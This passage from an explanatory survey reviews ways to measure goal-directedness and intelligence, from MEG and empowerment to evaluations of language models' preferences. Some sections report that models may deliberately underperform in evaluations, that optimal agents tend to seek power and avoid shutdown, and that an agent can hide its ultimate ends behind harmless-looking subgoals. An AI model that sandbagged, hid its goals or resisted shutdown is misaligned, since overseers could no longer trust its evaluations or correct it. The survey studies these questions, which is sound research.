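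The last path shows a weakness of having only two explanations. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would take exactly 200 bits for 100 steps, so both explanations are worse than guessing. The method still gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device, because a device and an agent are the only two options it considers. Similarly, the system that turns at walls couldn't have been identified as an agent that wants to avoid walls, since that wasn't one of the four goals.

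Reversed goals also appear here in a mild form, because the agent's error rate can be anything from 0 to 1. A system that never takes the best step toward the red balloon can count as an agent that wants the balloon but always chooses the wrong step. If there is one best move at every step, that explanation takes about 167 bits for 100 steps, fewer than guessing would take.

For a general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting devices and goals by description length. This raises the same problem that led Kosoy to count computation. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so the agent explanation can never score better than the device explanation by more than a fixed amount. If the weights also penalise devices for running time, everything may start to look like an agent, because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning. Orseau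 and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for each bit in a goal's description. The border between agents and devices then depends on penalties that somebody has to choose.

The result is a probability that a goal explains the behaviour better than a reflex does, and it doesn't increase with skill. The odds in favour of being an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the system that took 66 steps to do a 36-step journey, and about 940 to 1 for the one that went straight to its balloon.

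### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the verdict with a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end. It sees where the cheese is and runs toward it 80% of the time. We calculate its score in three steps:

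1. We choose a decision and a utility function to test. Here the decision is which way to run, and the utility is 1 with cheese and −1 without.
2. For every level of expected utility the mouse could reach, we find the most random behaviour that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In this case the candidates are mice that run toward the cheese with probability p, for every p from 0 to 1.
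3. We pick the candidate that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with guessing.

The best candidate has p = 0.8. Its average score for accuracy is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or −0.72. Guessing scores −1, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. In most problems the candidates choose by the same formula as Evans and colleagues' agents, but MEG also includes candidates that favour the worse option, such as mice that avoid the cheese.

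| Chance of running to the cheese | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores as highly for wanting cheese as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also mention the alternative in the last column, which makes the score negative whenever the system does worse than a random one.

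MEG satisfies some of the 2023 conditions. It stays the same if we rescale or shift the utilities, and random behaviour scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know the agent's utility function, we can score the agent against a whole class of them and keep the highest score. We can also name some variables and allow any utility function that depends on them. If the only variable is whether a mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases: the mouse prefers having the cheese, prefers not having it, or doesn't care.

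The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function may use. Suppose another mouse always runs right. It gets the cheese half the time, so no utility function about cheese predicts its behaviour better than guessing, and it scores 0. But if the utility function may depend on which way the mouse runs, "it likes running right" predicts its behaviour perfectly, and it scores 1 bit. A goal of this kind can be contrived to fit any behaviour. Kosoy penalises such goals for their complexity, whereas MacDermott and colleagues avoid them by leaving the system's own actions off the list of variables. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would tell us little.

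They also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the distant one. So if a saver can affect next year's wealth only through this year's bank balance, we can find the evidence in the bank balance without looking further ahead.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square toward the edge. It gets 10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. In one experiment they made the agent's policy steadily worse by mixing in random moves. They scored each policy for the actual reward, and then for the best reward function a small neural network could find. The scores use natural logarithms, so each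 unit is 1.44 bits.

| Random share | Actual reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall toward zero, as they should. But the first row is odd, because this agent tries to get the actual reward nine times out of ten, yet another reward function predicts its behavior far better. This is probably because the candidates in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its behavior therefore resembles that of a candidate with a small penalty for falling.

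In the other experiment the policies were optimal, and MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging it.

| Length of goal region | Actual reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the actual reward falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence. The score does fall across the first three rows, but it rises in the fourth. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a goal made up of only those squares predicts its behavior better. The best-scoring goal is therefore not the one the agent was pursuing. The top row also shows that the search is unreliable, since it should find a reward that does about as well as the actual one but stopped short. They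 warn that the search gives only a lower bound.

The observer must also be able to run different policies in the environment, and can't work from recordings alone. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ on the first move and so spend their time in different places.

MEG measures how much a goal helps predict behaviour, and the highest possible score depends on the number of decisions. A mouse that makes 100 correct left-or-right choices can score 100 bits, while a person who identifies which of two long proofs is valid can score only 1 bit, though that may take far more ability.

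### Learning to recognise pursuit of a goal

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure that is easier to compute. They compare drawing a policy at random from all possible policies with drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely the second method is to produce it than the first.

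This score can be calculated without working out the policy's goal. A program called a classifier learns from examples to tell which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods were equally likely at the start and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from the second, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, so a good policy has to account for rewards several steps ahead.

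Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions. In every state, one action leaves the agent where it is. They solved half of the worlds for a reward function and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the policy kept the agent in place. The second was the number of other states within reach, and the third was how soon the policy entered a loop. Combining several clues raised accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than a simple statistical model.

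These clues make sense on average, since an agent with a distant goal has to move to reach it, but they can mislead in particular cases. An agent that is already in its favourite place should stay there, and the classifier would count that against it.

Xu and Rivera then tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained one copy further on mathematics problems using the full text, and another using only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) from each text. They regard the second as similar to a sparse reward. They trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity, then tested it on copies trained on a different set of problems with one token, ten tokens or the full text. It put the three in the right order.

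The classifier detects an effect of how a model was trained, and this result shows that the effect carries over between sets of problems. But a model that learned from one token per text doesn't necessarily pursue more distant goals than one that learned from every token, and Xu and Rivera present no behaviour to show that it does. In the small worlds, by contrast, they measured how much a policy resembles those that are best for some goal.

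### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took the goal as given and tried to remove competence from the score. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities for a given goal:

Score = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

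This is like dividing an agent's gain by its largest possible gain, except that the maximum depends on what this agent can do. Suppose two models build towers, and a random tower is 15 cm high on average.

| | With full use of its abilities | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 17.4 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.75 |
| Model Q | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 1 |

P builds the higher tower, but Q gets the higher score because it did everything it could.

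Everitt and colleagues find out what a model can do by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the highest possible tower from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging sixteen measurements cuts it to 0.2 cm. They first record the model's errors when it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The height of the simulated towers shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when estimating a single block.

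In a second task, the model gets the heights and must plan two towers that are as equal in height as possible. In a third, it must also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all the earlier ones.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Newer models have overtaken all eight. Most of the eight fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores were within the margin of error of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building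 without taking them.

A model's score could differ from its performance on the task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task. When the task also required planning, they did no better than the other models, so they scored lower. No model did this combined task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built about as well as they had in the separate test.

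Models may get worse as a conversation grows longer, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement reduced the gap without eliminating it.

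The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that the tests measured a fairly stable property of the models, at least for stacking blocks.

The main difficulty is that the separate tests also require effort. A model that is equally careless in the tests and in the full task will seem to have little ability and to be using all of it. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible but may not hold if a model does badly in the tests on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that models may deliberately underperform during evaluation, and that good behaviour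 is weaker evidence of a system's goals the more capable the system is. It therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

The score also concerns only the goal that the tester assigns. The coin player who wants to lose earns 0.25 a round, compared with 0.33 for random guessing and 0.5 for the best policy. If she is able to play the best policy, she scores −0.5 for winning, which fairly describes how she uses her abilities for a goal she doesn't have. Similarly, a language model may stop measuring early because it learned in training to keep its answers short. The score is designed to measure how an agent uses its known abilities for an assigned goal, not how large those abilities are.

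### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of language models without assigning the models a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these descriptions, each pair in both orders, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

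Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The chance that a model chooses x over y is the chance that a draw from x's curve exceeds a draw from y's. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. They fit the means and variances to the model's answers, then check how well these predict other choices.

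The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples were circular (x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x), compared with the 25% expected if the choice within each pair were random. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, even when they had to work out the odds themselves, as when comparing a party's election victory with victories by its individual candidates.

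Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for how the utility of saving lives grows with the number saved, and inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such exchange rates are sensitive to small errors in utility, because the curve is logarithmic. If its slope is 1 for both countries, a utility gap of 2.3 means a tenfold exchange rate, and raising the gap by 0.7 doubles the rate.

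The fitted utilities also become more alike as models become more capable, which matters more for comparing agents with different goals. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this. If so, models trained on different data might agree less.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistently models choose. A program that always preferred whichever description came first in the alphabet would have no circular triples, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly, but it would be hard to say that it cared about the world. A consistent ranking also doesn't show that an agent can bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The researchers tested whether models act on their preferences, but only by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more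 than 60% of the time.

They also gave models a choice between $1,000 now and some other amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues gave their imaginary diners, and hyperbolic discounting fitted larger models better than smaller ones. So a model that ranks outcomes consistently today may still abandon its plans later, as Alice did when she passed the donut store.

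### Preferences and mistakes together

The most direct challenge to this method came in October 2026, when *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reported that the preferences models express in standard choice tasks don't consistently predict what they do in games. The paper also cites earlier evidence that a model's choices can change with the order of the options, the way a task is presented and the settings for reasoning. Asking about each pair in both orders only partly deals with the effect of order, because a model that always answers "A" picks each option once and so looks indifferent.

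Abels and colleagues mostly used choice tasks about how to divide money between two players or how much to give up for the environment. They didn't test the 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues, but they did show that consistent answers in one setting aren't enough to establish what a model will pursue in another.

Their own method infers preferences and mistakes from the same moves. The utility function has weights for the player's own earnings, the other player's earnings, the gap between the two, and the environment. Five further numbers describe how the player chooses:

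- how reliably it picks the better action
- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last move
- how often it acts at random

One of their games shows why both parts are necessary. Each player gets 10 tokens a round and can give some of them to a common fund. If each token given returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner always copies the player's previous move, a player who gives a token loses 0.6 now but gains 0.8 next round.

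| Player | Early rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | Gives | Keeps |
| Selfish, looks one round ahead | Keeps | Keeps |
| Cares equally about both players | Gives | Gives |

An observer who saw only the early rounds might think the first player was generous. If she assumed that everyone plans perfectly, she would also misread the second player, because a selfish player who planned ahead would give. The last round and games with other partners help tell them apart.

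Abels and colleagues used this game and two others, one about avoiding a shared loss and one about a shared resource that can run out. Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. They tested three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) with 24 descriptions of what to care about, and with no such description. For comparison, they gave the models 15 separate tests of preference.

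Allowing for mistakes, rather than assuming perfect planning, improved predictions of moves that hadn't been used to fit the numbers. Numbers fitted in one game also helped predict play in the others. The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, though the exact weights varied with the model and the game. Predictions that hold across games are better evidence of a stable goal than consistency within one set of questions, because the same preferences have to account for behaviour under different rules.

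The method still depends on assumptions about how players choose. Like Evans and colleagues' program, it excludes players that systematically favour worse actions. Abels and colleagues also tell each model exactly how its partner will behave, and assume that it believes them. If a model misunderstands the partner's rule, its false belief may look like a strange preference or poor planning.

To separate the strength of a model's preferences from how carefully it chooses, they also have to fix the scale of utility, so they make the weights for earnings, equality and the environment add up to 1. They put the environment on a scale comparable with money by matching the range of possible environmental outcomes to the average range of the two players' earnings, then vary the stakes from there. This resembles the equal-range method for comparing utilities. With another scale, a model that gives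 most weight to the environment might seem more or less careful than one that gives most weight to money.

Abels and colleagues come closer than the others to measuring competence separately from goals, but they don't produce a single score for it. Suppose one model plans ahead but often acts at random, while another never acts at random but looks only one round ahead. The first may do better in a long game with a partner who copies it, and the second in a game that lasts one round. To say which is more competent, we have to decide which games count and how much weight to give each.

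## 2005 to 2025: measures that do not mention the agent's goal

The paperclip machine and the staple machine have different goals, but both could use steel and electricity. Some researchers have therefore tried to score an agent without reference to its goal, by how much it has or gets of what almost any goal would require. If this worked, an observer could compare two agents without knowing their goals or finding a common unit for their utilities.

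### Counting the futures an agent can choose

One such measure is *empowerment*. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single utility function that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that very different creatures seem to strive for more options. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and an Othello player should, other things being equal, seek positions with more available moves.

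They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the most information that a sequence of actions can carry to what the agent senses afterwards:

Empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses at the end. I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. It depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence, so we use the frequencies that maximize it.

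Suppose an agent can reliably bring about any of eight states that look different to it. If it picks one at random, its sensors then show which one it picked, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so its empowerment is 3 bits. If it has twenty actions but they lead to the same eight states, its empowerment is still 3 bits. If it has a hundred actions and the world looks the same after all of them, its empowerment is 0. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If there are eight actions, and each leads to its intended state nine times in ten and otherwise to one of the other seven at random, empowerment falls to 2.25 bits.

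Unlike optimisation power, empowerment doesn't require ranking the states. But the 3 bits measure what the agent could do, so its empowerment is still 3 bits if it does nothing or brings about the state it likes least.

Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on an endless grid, where an agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In five moves it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A nearby immovable box blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can both push the box and sense it, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it also controls where the box ends up.

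Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. Klyubin and colleagues' other 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. This ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the effect. By the same rule, if the woman who sends bed nets abroad never hears what happened, her influence on how many people catch malaria adds nothing to her empowerment.

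### Particles that keep their options open

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer turned a similar idea into a law of motion. A system subject to random disturbances could follow many paths over the next few seconds. The entropy of these paths is high when there are many of them and none is much more probable than the rest. They imagined a force that pushes the system in whatever direction raises this entropy fastest. They had to choose how strong the force is and how far into the future the paths extend, but they didn't specify a goal.

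"Causal Entropic Forces" applied the force to four simulated systems. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls. In another, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it. From there, the cart could easily swing the pole to any other angle.

The other two were modelled on tests for animals. In one, a large disc couldn't fit into a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the other, two discs in separate compartments had to pull on both ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach, and they did. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might provide a general, and potentially universal, model of adaptive behaviour.

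The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked these claims in a *New Yorker* article, which phymath999 (2014) reposted. They called the physics make-believe, since real gas particles don't gather in the middle of a box and no physical law makes an unaided cart balance a pole. They also thought the examples were handpicked, and offered counterexamples. An ape offered a grape and a cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting to keep its options open, and people who marry deliberately give up options without being stupid. According to Marcus and Davis, the right behaviour emerges only if someone sets up the simulation so that this behaviour gives the system the most options.

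In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) defended part of the work. He pointed out that physicists often explore what would happen under a law that may not be real, and he found the paper sober. But he thought a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, was overblown. It claimed that the software could reproduce complex human behaviour and earn money trading stocks.

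Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more technical problem. The force pushes a particle only if the entropy of its future paths depends on where it starts. Suppose a walker in an open field tosses a coin ten times to decide whether to step left or right. She has 1,024 equally likely paths wherever she starts, so the entropy is the same at every starting point. Kappen showed that the same holds whenever time moves in steps and the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, and he argued that adding walls that particles bounce off elastically doesn't change this. The force should then be zero for both the particle and the pole. He allowed that the two puzzles might work if some of the moving parts were left out of the calculation, but Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't mentioned that condition.

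The grape example matters more than the physics for measuring ability. Keeping options open is useful because an agent can later give them up for something it wants. When the paperclip machine turns its last steel into paperclips, it can no longer use that steel for anything else, so a score based on open options falls just as the machine succeeds. The score therefore depends on when we measure it, and we can't tell the best time without knowing something about the goal.

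### Average power over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start with a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function, they work out the most that an agent could earn from its present state, and then they average:

Power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward in the present state)

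The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent does not control where it starts. The discount rate is γ, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per turn.

Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back, its power is only 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

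We can compare power with empowerment for an agent that can move at once to any of several states and stay there:

| States to choose from | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.999 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the number of options grows, but power levels off, because an agent with eight options can usually find one that is nearly as good as possible. So the two measures differ on how much an extra option is worth, even though both leave out the agent's own goal.

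Turner and colleagues also prove that in many environments, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose a patient agent must choose between a left path to one room and a right path to a hall with two rooms, and will stay forever in the room it chooses. There are six ways to rank three rooms without ties, and in four of them the best room is on the right. More generally, any goal that favours the left room can be turned into one that favours going right by swapping that room's place in the ranking with that of a room on the right. Being shut down is like taking the left path, because it usually leaves the agent with one possible future, while staying on leaves it with many.

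There can be exceptions. If we are certain that the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, then being shut down gives it the most power by this definition. Turner and colleagues showed that if we rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. That count is not a reason to dismiss good evidence that the agent has one particular goal.

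### Having power and gaining it

For each goal, Turner and colleagues calculate the reward that the best possible policy would earn from a given state, even if the agent in that state could never find that policy. The power of a state therefore doesn't depend on the agent's skill. An heir to a fortune has more power than a beggar, even if the beggar is the better planner. The objection from wealth applies more strongly here, because the heir may have done nothing to get the fortune.

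To measure skill, we have to look at how the agent's power changes. On the grid, an agent in open space has 5.93 bits of empowerment, and one in the best position near a box it can push has 7.79. An agent that starts in that position and stays there ends up with as much empowerment as one that moves there from open space, but only the second has gained 1.86 bits. A gain can come from luck, so we should compare it with what would have happened by default. If an agent wandering at random would reach a position that good one time in 16, getting there counts as 4 bits of optimisation power.

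But to calculate those 4 bits, we had to rank the positions by empowerment, which treats the agent as if it wanted to be empowered. This gives every agent the same goal, as Legg and Hutter did with reward. The hope is that empowerment is a good stand-in for most other goals.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a physical measure that divides the work a system does on its environment by the amount of information it irreversibly processes. This measure does not refer to a goal, but it captures only how much influence the system has relative to its processing. To evaluate a system on a specific task, the paper adds a second measure that counts only the influence that serves the goal.

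### Intelligence as success at instrumental goals

In 2025, the essay *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposed that an agent is intelligent "to the extent it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals". These are goals that agents with very different final goals would all pursue, because achieving them helps with so many other things. The essay takes the idea of such goals from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and gives the example of a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that both harness nuclear energy from stars.

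The definition includes the words "tends to" to remove the effect of luck. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent faces a range of environments, so an agent that plans well still gets credit if it happens to fail in the real one. The essay calls the definition rough and says it may have conceptual problems, such as treating agents as maximisers of expected utility. It also notes that the definition resembles the philosopher Nick Land's view that we can recognise intelligence by its avoidance of probable outcomes, which is close to optimisation power.

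One commenter objected that an agent can be intelligent in any game, even one that lasts a single turn and leaves no time to gather and use resources. The commenter thought the essay gave a way to measure intelligence but didn't define it. The essay's author replied that important achievements, such as inventing a technology, usually take many turns. Accuracy could be used as the measure for single questions, but then a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would look stupid. The author wanted a measure that would recognise a capable system even when it wasn't doing what people wanted.

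The definition achieves this for the two maximisers but not for the coin player who wants her nephew to keep the coins. She is losing money on purpose, although money is a clear example of a convergent instrumental goal.

### Goals as what is left over

The essay also offers a way to look for an agent's goals. We measure the intelligence of different agents that share its design, then see how equally intelligent ones still differ. The paperclip and staple maximisers would both gather energy for a very long time, but would differ in what they eventually made.

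This approach is meant for systems in which nobody has written down a utility function. A mouse's brain, for example, may contain learned estimates of how good various situations are, with no separate list of what the mouse ultimately wants. The essay illustrates this with a world of three states, called start, left and right. From start, the agent can go left or right, and it then stays there. The agent gives each state a value and always moves to the highest-valued state it can reach. To be consistent, the value of a state must equal the highest value the agent can get by its next move.

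| Left | Right | Start | Consistent? | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Right |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | Yes | Left |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | No | |

We can choose any values for left and right, but these determine the value of start. The two free values look like a utility function, although the agent's design contains only a list of three values. To change the agent's goal, we can raise the value of left from 2 to 7, but we also have to update start. Changing start alone makes the agent inconsistent, and in a larger world such an agent might waste time heading for a place that leads to nothing valuable.

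According to the essay, the free values are harder to find when an agent can revisit states. Suppose each of two rooms leads only to the other. Consistency requires the rooms to have equal values, so they share a single free value. Another problem arises if the original example gains a third action, waiting at start. If right and start are both worth 5, waiting leads to a state worth as much as right. The essay's simple version has no rewards or discounting, so the agent could wait forever and still be following its values.

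This definition can also confuse part of an agent's goal with its intelligence. Suppose the left state contains a power station and the right one a beach. An agent that prefers the beach gathers less energy, so by this definition it is less intelligent than one that prefers the power station. Two agents that both go left may value the power station differently, but that doesn't affect what they do here. The only difference in taste that affects behaviour is which state an agent prefers, and under this definition it counts as a difference in intelligence.

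Even when the method separates the two correctly, an observer may have to wait a long time to learn the goal. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* points out that an agent's pursuit of widely useful things doesn't reveal what it wants them for. An agent could do almost everything a harmless agent would do while getting most of the way to a more ambitious goal. If both machines spend their first year building power stations, we can rank them by how much electricity they produce, but we can't tell from that year which one wants paperclips.

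### Agents that need little, and agents that need a lot

The essay tests its definition on agents with unusual goals, including one that is very impatient. Suppose this agent cares half as much about each year as about the year before, and can either make 10 paperclips today or build a factory that delivers 1,000 in ten years. The 1,000 paperclips are worth about one paperclip to it now, so it makes the 10. That is the right decision by its own preferences, but the definition gives it a low score because it passed up the factory. The essay also suggests that a perfectly patient agent might invest too much in unlikely ways to prevent the heat death of the universe.

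The clearest case is an agent that wants to die as soon as possible. If it finds the fastest way, it succeeds completely but gains no resources. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. The essay accepts that this agent would be unintelligent by the essay's definition, and calls the agent's goal especially unintelligent. Under Yudkowsky's score for plans, this agent could get many bits if nearly every other plan would have kept it alive longer.

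A brilliant engineer who wants only to watch television will sit on the sofa and gather nothing while the set works, so she will look no more able than anyone else watching television. If the power fails, she may build a generator from scrap. Testing her in many environments would therefore reveal some of her ability only if enough of them made television hard to get, and how often it showed would depend on which environments the tester picked.

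Other goals raise the score. A miser who wants money for its own sake will hold more of it than an equally able person who spends it, and a curious agent may collect knowledge it has no plans to use. In a stranger example from the essay, agents believe in Newton's physics and happen to like certain arrangements of matter that, unknown to them, are working quantum computers. These agents would end up with powerful computers because of their taste, while agents with the same beliefs and other tastes would not. The essay calls this a bit of a weird case, because the agents have to stay wrong about physics. But agents that like building varied and interesting things might also stumble on useful discoveries more often than others, without being better at planning.

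### Which goals count

To say that something is useful for most goals, we need a way to count goals. *Instrumental convergence* gives a rough test: something passes if it seems intuitively that at least 90% of utility functions would favour policies that pursue it. But there are infinitely many utility functions, so a percentage has no meaning until we decide how much weight to give each one.

Even with a short list, the result can depend on how we divide the goals. Suppose an agent can have either a steelworks or a library. If the goals are paperclips, staples, bridges and theorems, the steelworks is better for three out of four. If we split theorems into algebra, geometry, logic and number theory, the library is better for four out of seven.

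Spreading the weight evenly doesn't settle this either, because there is more than one way to do it. Suppose all we know about a square sheet of metal is that its sides are between 0 and 2 metres long. The chance that the sides are shorter than 1 metre is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/4 if every area from 0 to 4 square metres is equally likely. The essay mentions this problem, known as Bertrand's paradox, in connection with goals. A distribution that looks even over goals described in terms of quantum mechanics may look like a very specific set of preferences to someone who describes the world in Newton's terms.

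So these measures don't require us to choose one goal, but they do require us to weight many, as we did when we averaged a machine's performance over a list of goals. If one agent gains more energy, money and knowledge than another from the same starting point, any positive weights on those three will rank it higher. One commenter on the essay suggested that this may be more common among very capable agents, because two agents that control the same number of bits may control quite different parts of the world, but those parts overlap more as the agents control more. For agents of modest ability, which include most of those anyone can test, the weights could easily decide the ranking.

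### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical agents like AIXI and as physically possible ones.

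If intelligence means success at gathering resources and other useful things, the thesis has clear exceptions. An agent that wants to die immediately cannot be very intelligent by this definition, however well it plans. According to the essay, Bostrom and Yudkowsky would agree that such cases exist and that the thesis needs some conditions to exclude them. But these exceptions follow from the definition. If we gave a superb planner this goal and changed nothing else, its score would collapse. That seems a better reason to doubt the score than to conclude that the agent has become less intelligent.

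This objection does not refute the essay's more cautious point that anyone who claims goals and intelligence vary independently has to say which changes to an agent count as changes to its goal. In the three-state world, we couldn't change one value without adjusting another. Adding a habit of digging ditches and refilling them would usually make an agent worse at getting resources, even if someone called the habit a new goal. There may be a design in which an agent is equally intelligent whatever its goal, but according to the essay, it would probably be difficult to find.
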